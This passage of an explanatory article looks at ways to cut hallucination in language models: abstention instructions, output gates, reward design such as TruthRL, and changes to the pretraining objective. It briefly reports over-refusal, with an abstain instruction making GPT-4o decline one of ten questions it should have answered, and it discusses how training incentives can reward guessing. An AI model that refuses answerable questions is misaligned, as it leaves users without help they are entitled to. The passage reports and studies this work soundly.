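*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to abstain with a gate that blocks unstable or poorly supported answers. With the instruction, GPT-4o declined one of ten questions it should have answered. The gate caused no needless refusals, but when two supplied sources conflicted, it let through answers that picked one side in seven of ten cases, because the model consistently picked the same side. The samples are too small to give reliable rates, but the pattern fits what is known about methods that look for disagreement between answers, which miss errors the model makes consistently.

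### Errors that a different reward leaves

TruthRL's comparison of two rewards is better evidence for the incentive explanation than the dates and rankings of commercial models, because only the reward differed. But the experiment covers only rewards used in training, so it doesn't show that public leaderboards led developers to choose such rewards.

The remaining errors fit the other explanation better. A reward can't add a fact that the training text lacked, and it works only as well as the model can detect gaps in its knowledge. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI preprint, said in a talk on it that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The trials are compatible with that, but when a model detects those gaps poorly, getting close to zero means losing most of the correct answers too. Most of these trials used models with fewer than ten billion parameters,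 and larger models may detect the gaps better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest.

Developers could also intervene earlier, by changing pretraining so that "I don't know" is penalized less than a wrong prediction of the next word. Vempala mentioned this option to IBM's online magazine, Think, but warned that it might have "other undesirable consequences". Researchers do not fully understand why predicting the next word works so well for generating whole documents, so they cannot tell in advance whether a different objective would make the model worse at other tasks.
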